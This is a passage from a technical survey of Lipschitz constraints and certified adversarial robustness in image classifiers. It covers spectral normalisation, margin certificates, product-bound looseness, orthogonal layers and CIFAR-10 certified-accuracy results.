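| RegNetX | 91.8 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 23.7 | 93.9 / 27.7 | 93.4 / 23.2 |

The strongest setting of every method made every network easier to attack, and often more accurate on clean images. Milder settings had mixed effects. Clipping the singular values of ResNet-18 at 1.5, for example, raised its accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 43.2%. Liang and Huang also trained the four networks with three kinds of adversarial training. The layers of these robust networks had infinity-norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

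This is strong evidence against using small layer norms to make networks robust, but weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant itself. Clipping limits only the convolutions, and networks such as ResNet also contain batch normalisation layers, which can scale the signal back up. Gouk and colleagues had found that they needed to limit those layers too. Liang and Huang tried no method meant to give the whole network a small constant. They suggest that robustness falls at the strongest settings because a network with restricted weights keeps its accuracy by becoming less smooth locally, but this explanation has not been tested.

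### Spectral normalisation added to adversarial training

A constraint on the weights may still help adversarial training by improving its accuracy on new data. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on new images much less well than attacks on their training images. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, tried to close this gap by limiting each layer's spectral norm to a value $\beta$, which they chose from four to six candidates on 500 held-out images.

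Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they estimated the norm of the convolution itself, using power iteration that alternately applies the convolution and its transpose. They found that Miyato and colleagues' popular shortcut did not control this norm properly and gave classifiers that did worse on new data. For GANs, Lin and colleagues found that the shortcut worked better than the strict version until they rescaled the strict version. Tuning $\beta$ has much the same effect as this rescaling.

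For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation raised test accuracy under attack by 9 points with one-step adversarial training, 11 points with a 15-step version, and 4 points with a variant that penalises the size of the attacker's change instead of setting a hard limit on it. It improved accuracy in almost all of 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. To test memorisation, Farnia and colleagues gave the training images random labels. AlexNet could still fit these labels under adversarial training, but much less easily with spectral normalisation.

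Normalisation alone, without adversarial training, also made AlexNet harder to attack. This seems to contradict Liang and Huang, but the experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Farnia and colleagues attacked in the 2-norm, with methods weaker than AutoAttack, and their main networks had no batch normalisation, which can undo the Lipschitz limit. Those networks also had no weight decay or dropout, so the main experiments measure gains over an unregularised network. A practitioner who already uses regularisation should expect smaller gains.

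Few recent papers repeat these comparisons. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* compares two fully connected networks, both about 45% accurate, one of them trained to keep its Lipschitz bound at 15.2. It finds that an attacker must change the input more to fool the constrained network, but the comparison covers only one pair of rather inaccurate networks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists penalties on spectral norms, Jacobians and input gradients as ways to limit the Lipschitz constant during training, so the methods remain in use.

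### Other things that a constraint changes

The gains in these experiments could also come from changes in the size of the scores, the size of the training steps or the speed of learning.

Doubling every score of a classifier doubles its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions, so the network is exactly as hard to fool as before. Robustness depends on the constant relative to the margin, and limiting the weights reduces both. The standard classification loss keeps falling as scores grow on images the network already classifies correctly, so the weights can grow without end if training continues, as Farnia and colleagues note. Limiting the weights stops this growth and may act much like stopping training early.

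Constraining the weights also changes the training steps, especially with batch normalisation. Halving the weights of a layer followed by batch normalisation leaves the normalised output the same but doubles the gradient with respect to the weights. A step of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate then changes the weights four times as much, relative to their size. Gouk and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by van Laarhoven that weight decay has no regularising effect in such networks and only alters the effective learning rate. Their constraint improved results most in networks with batch normalisation. They also limited the scale of the normalisation layers, so the gain could come from the limit on the function's Lipschitz constant, from the change in effective learning rate, or from both.

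The number of training epochs (passes through the training data) can determine whether a constrained or an unconstrained network looks better. When Gouk and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, the networks without a norm limit had much higher test accuracy for the first 120. The limited networks caught up only after the learning rate had fallen. Parseval networks, by contrast, learned faster than ordinary ones.

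Gogianu and colleagues separated such effects in reinforcement learning by copying the change in step size into a network with no constraint. None of the classifier experiments described here includes that control. Roth and colleagues came closest, by matching the networks on clean accuracy before comparing their robustness. Work by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also suggests that smaller gradients may not be the only source of robustness. They trained a Swin Transformer to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalizing the gradients' length. It kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

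## What has been proved about robustness

Szegedy and colleagues left open how small a Lipschitz bound must be to rule out adversarial examples. A few lines of algebra answer this by converting a classifier's scores and its Lipschitz bound into a distance within which no attack can succeed. Getting a bound small enough to make that distance useful has been much harder.

### The margin certificate

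Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores that a classifier gives to an input $x$, and suppose that $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the 2-norm. Let $y$ be the class with the highest score and $j$ any other class. An attacker adds $\delta$ to $x$, which changes the scores by $a=F(x+\delta)-F(x)$. Since $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz, $\|a\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$.

The lead of class $y$ over class $j$ changes by $a_y-a_j$. If $a$ has length $s$, the worst it can do is lower one score by $s/\sqrt2$ and raise the other by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,s$. Therefore

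$$F_y(x+\delta)-F_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ F_y(x)-F_j(x)-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The right-hand side stays positive for every $j$ as long as $\delta$ is shorter than

$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $M(x)$ is the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. With $L=1$ and top scores of 2.0 and 1.3, for example, no change shorter than 0.49 can alter the answer.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this form of the certificate. Once $L$ is known, computing the certificate requires only the scores. Brau and colleagues state it for other norms: the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 for the infinity-norm and 1 for the 1-norm, with $L$ measured in the same norm. A two-class classifier can use a single score $f$ whose sign determines the predicted class, and its certified radius is $|f(x)|/L$.

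A local version came a year earlier, from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They choose a ball of radius $R$ around $x$ and find the steepest slope of the lead $F_y-F_j$ anywhere in it. The lead cannot disappear before the input has moved by the lead divided by that slope. This holds only inside the ball, so the guarantee is also at most $R$, and one picks the $R$ that gives the best result:

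$$r(x)=\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)}{\max_{\|z-x\|\le R}\|\nabla F_y(z)-\nabla F_j(z)\|_2}\right\}.$$

Steep regions far from $x$ do not weaken the local formula's guarantee, and neither does movement that all the scores share. For example, if a classifier with one input has the scores $100x$ and $100x+1$, the second score is always higher, so the local formula gives an unlimited radius. But the vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant of about 141, so the margin certificate gives a radius of only 0.005. The local formula is exact for linear classifiers. For networks, the steepest slope in a ball is hard to bound, and Hein and Andriushchenko did so only for networks with one hidden layer.

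Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one. A network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified ball. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a valid upper bound $L$. Power iteration underestimates spectral norms, so it gives too small an $L$ and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues also describe work by Tobler and others, who formally verified a certifier and found exploitable errors in the reference code of a published method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

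### A large margin that disappears quickly

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless one also knows the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinarily trained ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

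No valid certificate for the ResNet-56 could exceed 0.07 on this image, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least $10.2/(\sqrt2\times0.07)$, or about 103. The 1-Lipschitz network's radius of 0.24 is more than three times as large but still small. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 8-bit scale.

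If the ResNet-56's Lipschitz constant were 103 and someone could prove it, the certified radius would be as large as this image allows. In practice, the bound one can compute for a deep network is the product of its layers' bounds. For AlexNet, the layer bounds from Szegedy and colleagues multiply to roughly 790,000, so a margin of 10 guarantees robustness only within a radius of about 0.000009, which is too small to be useful.

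### Why the product bound is loose

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme example with two neurons, much like the one that Liang and Huang used:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, the second neuron's input is never positive, so it always outputs zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is $1000\times1000=10^6$. Kuang and colleagues cite measurements on real networks in which the bound was too large by factors from about $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$.

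Neurons can also cancel each other. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2).$$

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$ has weight matrices $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is 2. If $b_1=b_2$, the terms cancel and the true constant is 0. If $b_1=1$ and $b_2=-1$, the function rises with slope 1 between $-1$ and $1$, and the true constant is 1. The bound is 2 in both cases because it does not depend on the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Kuang and colleagues prove that with $d$ such neurons the bound grows in proportion to $d$, while the true constant can be anything from 0 to a similar size, depending only on the biases. In a deep network these errors multiply from layer to layer.

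Some of the looseness comes only from how one writes the network down. If one multiplies all the weights entering a ReLU neuron by a positive number and divides the weights leaving it by the same number, the network computes the same function. The product bound, however, changes. The two-layer example at the beginning of this report had

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

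a product bound of 6 and a true constant of 3. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3 gives

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the product bound is now exactly 3. Rescaling the same neuron by 100 in the other direction gives weights of 300 and 0.01 and a bound of 600. Every ReLU network therefore has an equivalent version whose product bound is as large as one likes.

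The best-known tighter bounds use semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. They rely on the slope of ReLU always lying between 0 and 1. For example, both terms in $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ can only rise as $x$ rises, so the slope of their difference is never steeper than 3. A bound that lets each term slope either way gives $3+2=5$, and the true constant is 1. Semidefinite programs are slow to solve, and they also ignore the added constants.

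Kuang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement comes from rescaling alone. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer on handwritten digits, and its product bound was 26.78. A fast semidefinite method, ECLipsE, lowered the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Finding the best rescaling of the neurons and then taking the ordinary product gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, so rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. The network is tiny by current standards, and its product bound was already within a factor of 1.5 of ECLipsE's, so the experiment does not show how much rescaling would help a network with a bound in the billions.

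### Which part of the certificate is loose?

The certified radius may be smaller than the true distance to a wrong answer because the product bound may exceed the global Lipschitz constant, the global constant may exceed the local one, and even the local constant may overstate how fast the margin falls. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the guarantees from their local formula with those from the product of the layers' norms, on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. On average, the product gave radii 0.21 to 0.69 times as large as the local formula did on handwritten digits, and 0.13 to 0.24 times as large on CIFAR-10, depending on the regularisation. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

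Their comparison combines the looseness of the product with the difference between global and local constants. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the two effects separately for a small convolutional network. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find and used an attack to estimate the true distance. The table gives the factor by which each step made the radius too small.

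| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound instead of global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global instead of local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of distance found by attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, nearly all the loss in radius came from the computed bound. A perfect algorithm for the global constant would have given radii within about a factor of two of the attack's. These factors are estimates, because the largest gradient found is only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. The first factor, 39.9, may be too high, but it could be much smaller without changing the conclusion.

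The second column comes from Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training. Before computing the usual classification loss, this method adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every score except that of the correct class, where $c$ is the radius that the user wants to certify. The loss is then low only if the correct class wins by more than $\sqrt2\,cL$, which is the condition for a certified radius of $c$. The method recomputes $L$ from the weights at every step, so training can lower the loss by widening the margins or by shrinking $L$. If $c$ is too large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every input the same scores.

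The median certified radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with margin training. An attack on the ordinary network needed a median change of 0.97 to succeed, so the margin-trained network was typically proved safe against changes about as large as those that broke the ordinary one.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer wide residual network on photographs of house numbers. The table gives percentage accuracy under an attack whose size is limited in the 2-norm.

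| Size of attack | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral-norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

The two methods that limit layer norms without regard to the margin did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this partly to the batch normalisation layers, which those methods do not limit but their own method includes in $L$. The certified radii were much smaller than on the digits, with a median of about 0.029. Raising the median above 0.08 required a different architecture and lowered accuracy by about ten points.

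### Why a penalty tightens the bound

The ordinary training loss does not penalise a large product bound. Many weight settings of an overparameterised network compute nearly the same function, but their product bounds can differ greatly. If the loss includes the bound, training can find a setting with a smaller product without changing the function much.

Kuang and colleagues study a simplified case, a network with no nonlinear functions that computes the identity, $W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1=I$. They prove that minimising the product bound while keeping the function fixed recovers the true Lipschitz constant, which is 1. For example, the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$ multiply to the identity but have a product bound of 10. The bound cannot fall below 1, because the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and it equals 1 exactly when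 each matrix stretches every direction by the same factor. They prove no such theorem for networks with nonlinear functions, where the strongest direct evidence remains the drop from 39.9 to 1.42 that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

Kuang and colleagues test whether the product bound is good enough to train with. They add the bound to the loss with a weight $\mu$, and every 200 steps they multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target. They also use a new nonlinear function that replaces each number $u$ with the pair $(\cos u,\sin u)$. As $u$ changes, the pair moves around a circle at constant speed, so a neuron can't go dead the way the ReLU neuron in their example does. The added constants are also unnecessary with this function, because shifting the input of a sine gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the original input.

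Digit classifiers were trained under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, all between 10 and 100. The table shows the training loss for three of these limits. Sandwich layers and convex potential layers are 1-Lipschitz by construction.

| Limit | Sandwich layers | Convex potential layers | ReLU, penalised product bound | Cosine and sine, penalised product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
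| 27.8 | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The full method had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, all of them above 17. With ReLU, the penalised product bound matched Sandwich layers when the limit was loose but had more than seven times their loss at the tightest limit, so part of the gain comes from the new nonlinear function. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the differences in loss hardly affected how many digits the networks classified correctly. These results suggest that the product bound is a reasonable constraint to train under, but they do not measure how close it came to the true Lipschitz constant.

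### What a constrained network can compute

A tight limit is of little use if it excludes functions we need. The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The weights are $(1,-1)$ in the first layer and $(1,1)$ in the second, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Scaling the weights down until the bound is 1 turns the function into $|x|/2$.

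*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but that the methods then used to compute the constant had theoretical and practical limits. For example, the absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no ReLU network whose layers all have an infinity-norm of at most 1 can approximate it.

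A two-layer network that uses the sorting function of Anil and colleagues as its activation can compute $|x|$ exactly with weight matrices of spectral norm 1. The first layer sends $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting in descending order gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and multiplying by $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives $|x|$. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it has Lipschitz constant 1. The product bound for the network is therefore 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

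The general theorem that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function $f$ builds on the same idea. For any two points, a network can match $f$ at both, because the two values respect the Lipschitz limit. The proof fixes one point and takes the maximum of many such functions, which is nowhere far below $f$. The minimum of these maxima over many fixed points is also nowhere far above $f$. Maxima and minima of 1-Lipschitz functions are still 1-Lipschitz, and a network can compute them by sorting pairs of numbers. The proof limits the infinity-norm of the weights after the first layer. Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds for weights limited in the 2-norm, which most certificates use, though in experiments they found no function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) studies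 the same networks further, starting with the piecewise linear functions that they can represent exactly.

ReLU itself is not the problem, provided that the network has residual connections of the right kind. Consider the layer $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It equals $-x$ for positive $x$ and $x$ for negative $x$, so it computes $-|x|$, and changing the sign gives the absolute value. Adding the constants of the two terms would suggest a bound of 3, but the true constant is 1. Convex potential layers generalise this to

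$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz for any $W$ because the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual ReLU networks of this family can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. It also proves a version in which the layers have a fixed width, only three more than the number of inputs. Results for several outputs are less settled.

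### Decision boundaries and the choice of loss

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that, contrary to a common belief, 1-Lipschitz classifiers can draw complicated boundaries between classes and need not be less accurate than unconstrained ones. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its predictions.

For two classes, we can also construct a 1-Lipschitz classifier directly from any decision boundary. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. For two points on the same side, the distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between the points. For points on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so the two distances add up to at most the segment's length. The function is therefore 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary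 is. Its certificate is the best possible, since $|f(x)|$ is exactly the distance to a change of answer.

The constraint does limit the size of the scores. If two images of opposite classes are 0.2 apart, a 1-Lipschitz function can give them scores that differ by at most 0.2. The usual loss rewards large scores, so widening the margin on easy images may lower it more than classifying a difficult pair correctly. *Pay attention to your loss* concludes that the settings of the loss control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

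A small example shows how this works. A line has 100 points of the negative class at $-1$, 99 points of the positive class at $1$, and one stray positive point at $-0.9$. The function $f(x)=x$ misclassifies the stray point and has a certified radius of 1 at all the others. The function $f(x)=x+0.95$ classifies every point correctly, but its certified radius is only 0.05 at 101 of them. Suppose training uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)})$, where $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ and $\tau$ is a scale that the user chooses. With $\tau=1$, the average loss is 0.32 for $f(x)=x$ and 0.40 for $f(x)=x+0.95$. With $\tau=100$, the losses are 0.45 and 0.003. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, so the constraint allows either one, and $\tau$ determines which has the lower loss.

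Brau and colleagues describe the same effect in losses used in practice, where the user usually controls it through the temperature, $1/\tau$. A higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. An unconstrained network can match the effect of a large $\tau$ by scaling up its weights, so the user has no comparable control over the trade-off.

### Robustness to a changed distribution

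The margin certificate deals with one input at a time. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, consider an adversary who replaces the whole data distribution $\mu$ by any distribution $\nu$ within Wasserstein distance $\rho$. If the adversary can't change labels, and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the input, their bound has the form

$$\max_{W(\mu,\nu)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\ell]+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell).$$

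The averages of a loss $\ell$ under two distributions differ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ times the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, by the same Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality used in the Wasserstein GAN. An ordinary adversarial attack that moves each input by at most $\rho$ produces a distribution within distance $\rho$ of the original, so it can raise the average loss by at most $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$.

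Cranko and colleagues then replace the Lipschitz constant by the product bound, and the product by a sum:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(W_i)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(W_i)^n,$$

where $n$ is the number of layers. They call the resulting penalty virtually identical to that of Yoshida and Miyato. In their conclusion they write that Lipschitz-constrained networks train faster, resist attacks better and generalise better, and that the link to distributional robustness explains this success.

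The inequality compares values of the loss, so it has no bearing on how fast an optimiser lowers the loss. It applies to new data only if the true distribution lies within distance $\rho$ of the training set. In high dimensions, that requires a large $\rho$. Stanczuk and colleagues found that even two batches of real face photographs are a large Wasserstein distance apart.

Yoshida and Miyato's penalty also matches the bound only loosely. It squares each spectral norm, whereas the bound raises it to the power $n$, so the two agree only for two layers. With 19 layers, a penalty that followed the bound would be 524,288 times as large for a layer with norm 2 as for one with norm 1, compared with four times as large under the squared penalty. The guarantee is also often too weak to be useful. For the 19-layer network that Gouk and colleagues limited to a norm of 4 per layer, the product bound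 is about 270 billion. With $\rho=0.01$, the theorem allows the average loss to rise by billions, although guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

The experiments undercut the explanation more directly for robustness, because careful tests did not find the success that the theorem would explain. Roth and colleagues found that Yoshida and Miyato's penalty did not make networks substantially more robust, and Tsuzuku and colleagues' results on house numbers agree.

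Later work, notably *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020), proved that the inequality is an equality under broad conditions. That paper's new training methods and experiments concern kernel classifiers, an older kind of model. The equality also shows what kind of adversary the Lipschitz penalty guards against. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes how this adversary reaches the maximum by moving a tiny fraction $q$ of the data by the distance $\rho/q$ and letting $q$ shrink towards zero. With $\rho=0.1$, moving one image in a thousand means moving it by 100. The longest diagonal of the space of CIFAR-10 images is only about 55, so the result is no longer an image. An adversary who makes small changes to every image is much weaker, and Liang and Huang proved that a network can withstand such changes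 even with a large global Lipschitz constant.

### Training that ends at fragile networks

None of these theorems explains why ordinary training produces fragile networks. In 2022 Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir partly explained this for two-layer ReLU networks by proving that training can end at a fragile network even though a robust network of the same kind fits the same data.

A linear classifier shows where the fragility comes from. Suppose there are $m$ training points $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt d$ and all at right angles to one another, with labels $y_i=\pm1$. The linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives each point the score $y_i$ is

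$$w=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_ix_i.$$

The linear classifier's weight vector has length $\sqrt{m/d}$, so every training point lies at distance $\sqrt{d/m}$ from the boundary. But the points are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a boundary drawn halfway between opposite classes would be $\sqrt{d/2}$ from each point. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, these distances are 10 and about 71. The linear classifier is fragile because it uses every training point's direction at once. An attacker who moves the input a little in all of these directions gets the sum of their effects.

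A ReLU network can represent a more robust boundary than the linear classifier, but Vardi and colleagues proved that training need not find it. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on points that are nearly at right angles. Once gradient flow classifies every point correctly, it moves towards solutions that satisfy the optimality conditions for minimising the size of the weights at a given margin. For every such solution, an input change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to change the classification, as it is for the linear classifier, although a network exists that withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$.

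Spencer Frei, Vardi, Peter Bartlett and Nathan Srebro proved a related result in 2023 for data that form clusters. On such data, gradient flow finds two-layer networks that are accurate on new examples but fragile, even when the networks have far more parameters than there are training examples.

These results are a reason to constrain the function and not just the weights. In the example with $m$ points, take any 1-Lipschitz function $f$ with a single output. Its scores at two points of opposite classes differ by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, so its smallest score, in absolute value, is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$. The signed distance to the better boundary reaches that value at every training point. The 1-Lipschitz function with the largest margin is therefore also the most robust, but the largest-margin network among those with small weights need not be. The proofs cover only two-layer networks and special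 data. They show that gradient descent can miss the robust function without a Lipschitz constraint or something similar, but they do not show that it would find that function under a Lipschitz constraint.

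## Certified accuracy on benchmarks

The margin certificate gives each test image a radius, and certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10 with a 2-norm radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The best score at this radius rose from about 62% in 2021 to 81.7% in 2026.

### Layers that preserve length

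Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes a network 1-Lipschitz, but it can leave the other singular values small. A signal that each layer scales by a singular value of 0.5 shrinks to about a thousandth of its size after ten layers. The margin shrinks with it, while the certificate is still computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices avoid this shrinkage because they preserve the length of every vector.

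Most methods obtain such matrices by parameterisation. The optimiser changes a free matrix, a fixed formula turns it into the weights, and the gradient passes back through the formula. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

where $V$ is a free matrix with more rows than columns. The matrix $P=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$ projects onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, so $P^{\top}=P$ and $P^2=P$. Therefore $W^{\top}W=(I-2P)^2=I-4P+4P=I$, and $W$ is orthogonal. With $V=(1,2)^{\top}$, for example,

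$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix reverses the direction $(1,2)$ and leaves the perpendicular direction $(2,-1)$ unchanged. A training step can move $V$ anywhere, and $W$ remains a reflection as long as the columns of $V$ stay independent. A quarter turn is orthogonal but not a reflection, so producing one takes two of these layers in a row. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of these layers did as well as networks built from more general layers.

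Other formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix $A=\theta-\theta^{\top}$ with $\theta$ unconstrained. Both the Cayley transform $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ and the matrix exponential of $A$ are orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, require only that the matrix never lengthen a vector. They divide each column of $\theta$ by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the corresponding row of $\theta^{\top}\theta$, so columns that overlap more with others shrink more. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ becomes one with singular values 1 and 0.41, which is not orthogonal. After training, the rescaled matrices end up close to orthogonal.

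Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. One solution works with the image's frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution multiplies the channels at each frequency by a separate small matrix. Applying one of the formulas above to each of these matrices makes the whole convolution orthogonal. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer.

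Some constructions are only approximately orthogonal. Skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC) approximate the exponential with a limited number of terms of an infinite series. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) approximates the inverse square root of a matrix by Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that this method lost orthogonality with a common random initialisation, even in 64-bit arithmetic. They chose the reflection formula partly because it needs no such approximation.

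In the last group, the constraint covers a layer together with its nonlinear function. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the convex potential layers described earlier. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) gives a common algebraic framework for existing layers that researchers had derived in very different ways. It also proposes a layer that combines the residual form with Prach and Lampert's rescaling.

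### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that each step keeps them orthogonal, without using such a formula.

An ordinary step would not. Suppose the weights are the identity matrix and the gradient calls for a small rotation. Adding the update gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.1\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

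which stretches every vector by a factor of 1.005. A thousand such steps would multiply lengths by about 145. The new optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. What remains corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, and the update multiplies the weights by the exponential of $A$. In the example, this is an exact rotation by 0.1 radians.

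Computing the exponential takes a lot of computation for large matrices, but large networks train with small steps, for which a few terms of its series are accurate. Hu and colleagues keep terms up to $A^2$, $A^3$ or $A^4$, depending on the size of the step, and compute the full exponential only for large steps. Small errors build up, so after each pass through the data they replace every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.3% instead of 73.2%.

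Brau and colleagues know of no version of this optimiser that works directly on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels, shifts some of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and rotates them back. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, neighbouring pixels can't interact, and accuracy on unaltered images drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

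Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution within one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails for kernels as wide as the image. For example, the kernel $(1,1,1,-1)/2$ preserves the length of every input on a row of four pixels. The claim holds for kernels much smaller than the image, which are the ones that matter here.

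### Losses that reward the margin

By the margin certificate, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin $M$ of at least $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ to certify a radius of $\epsilon$. For a radius of 36/255, this is 0.2. The hinge loss asks for exactly this:

$$\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,\epsilon-M).$$

It is zero for an image that already has its certificate and grows steadily as the margin falls short.

The ordinary classification loss has no target radius, and it can widen the margins of easy images at the expense of hard ones, as in the earlier example with a stray point. With two classes, the size of its gradient with respect to the margin $M$ is $1/(1+e^{M})$. At a margin of 1, five times what the image needs, the gradient is still 60% as large as at a margin of 0.2.

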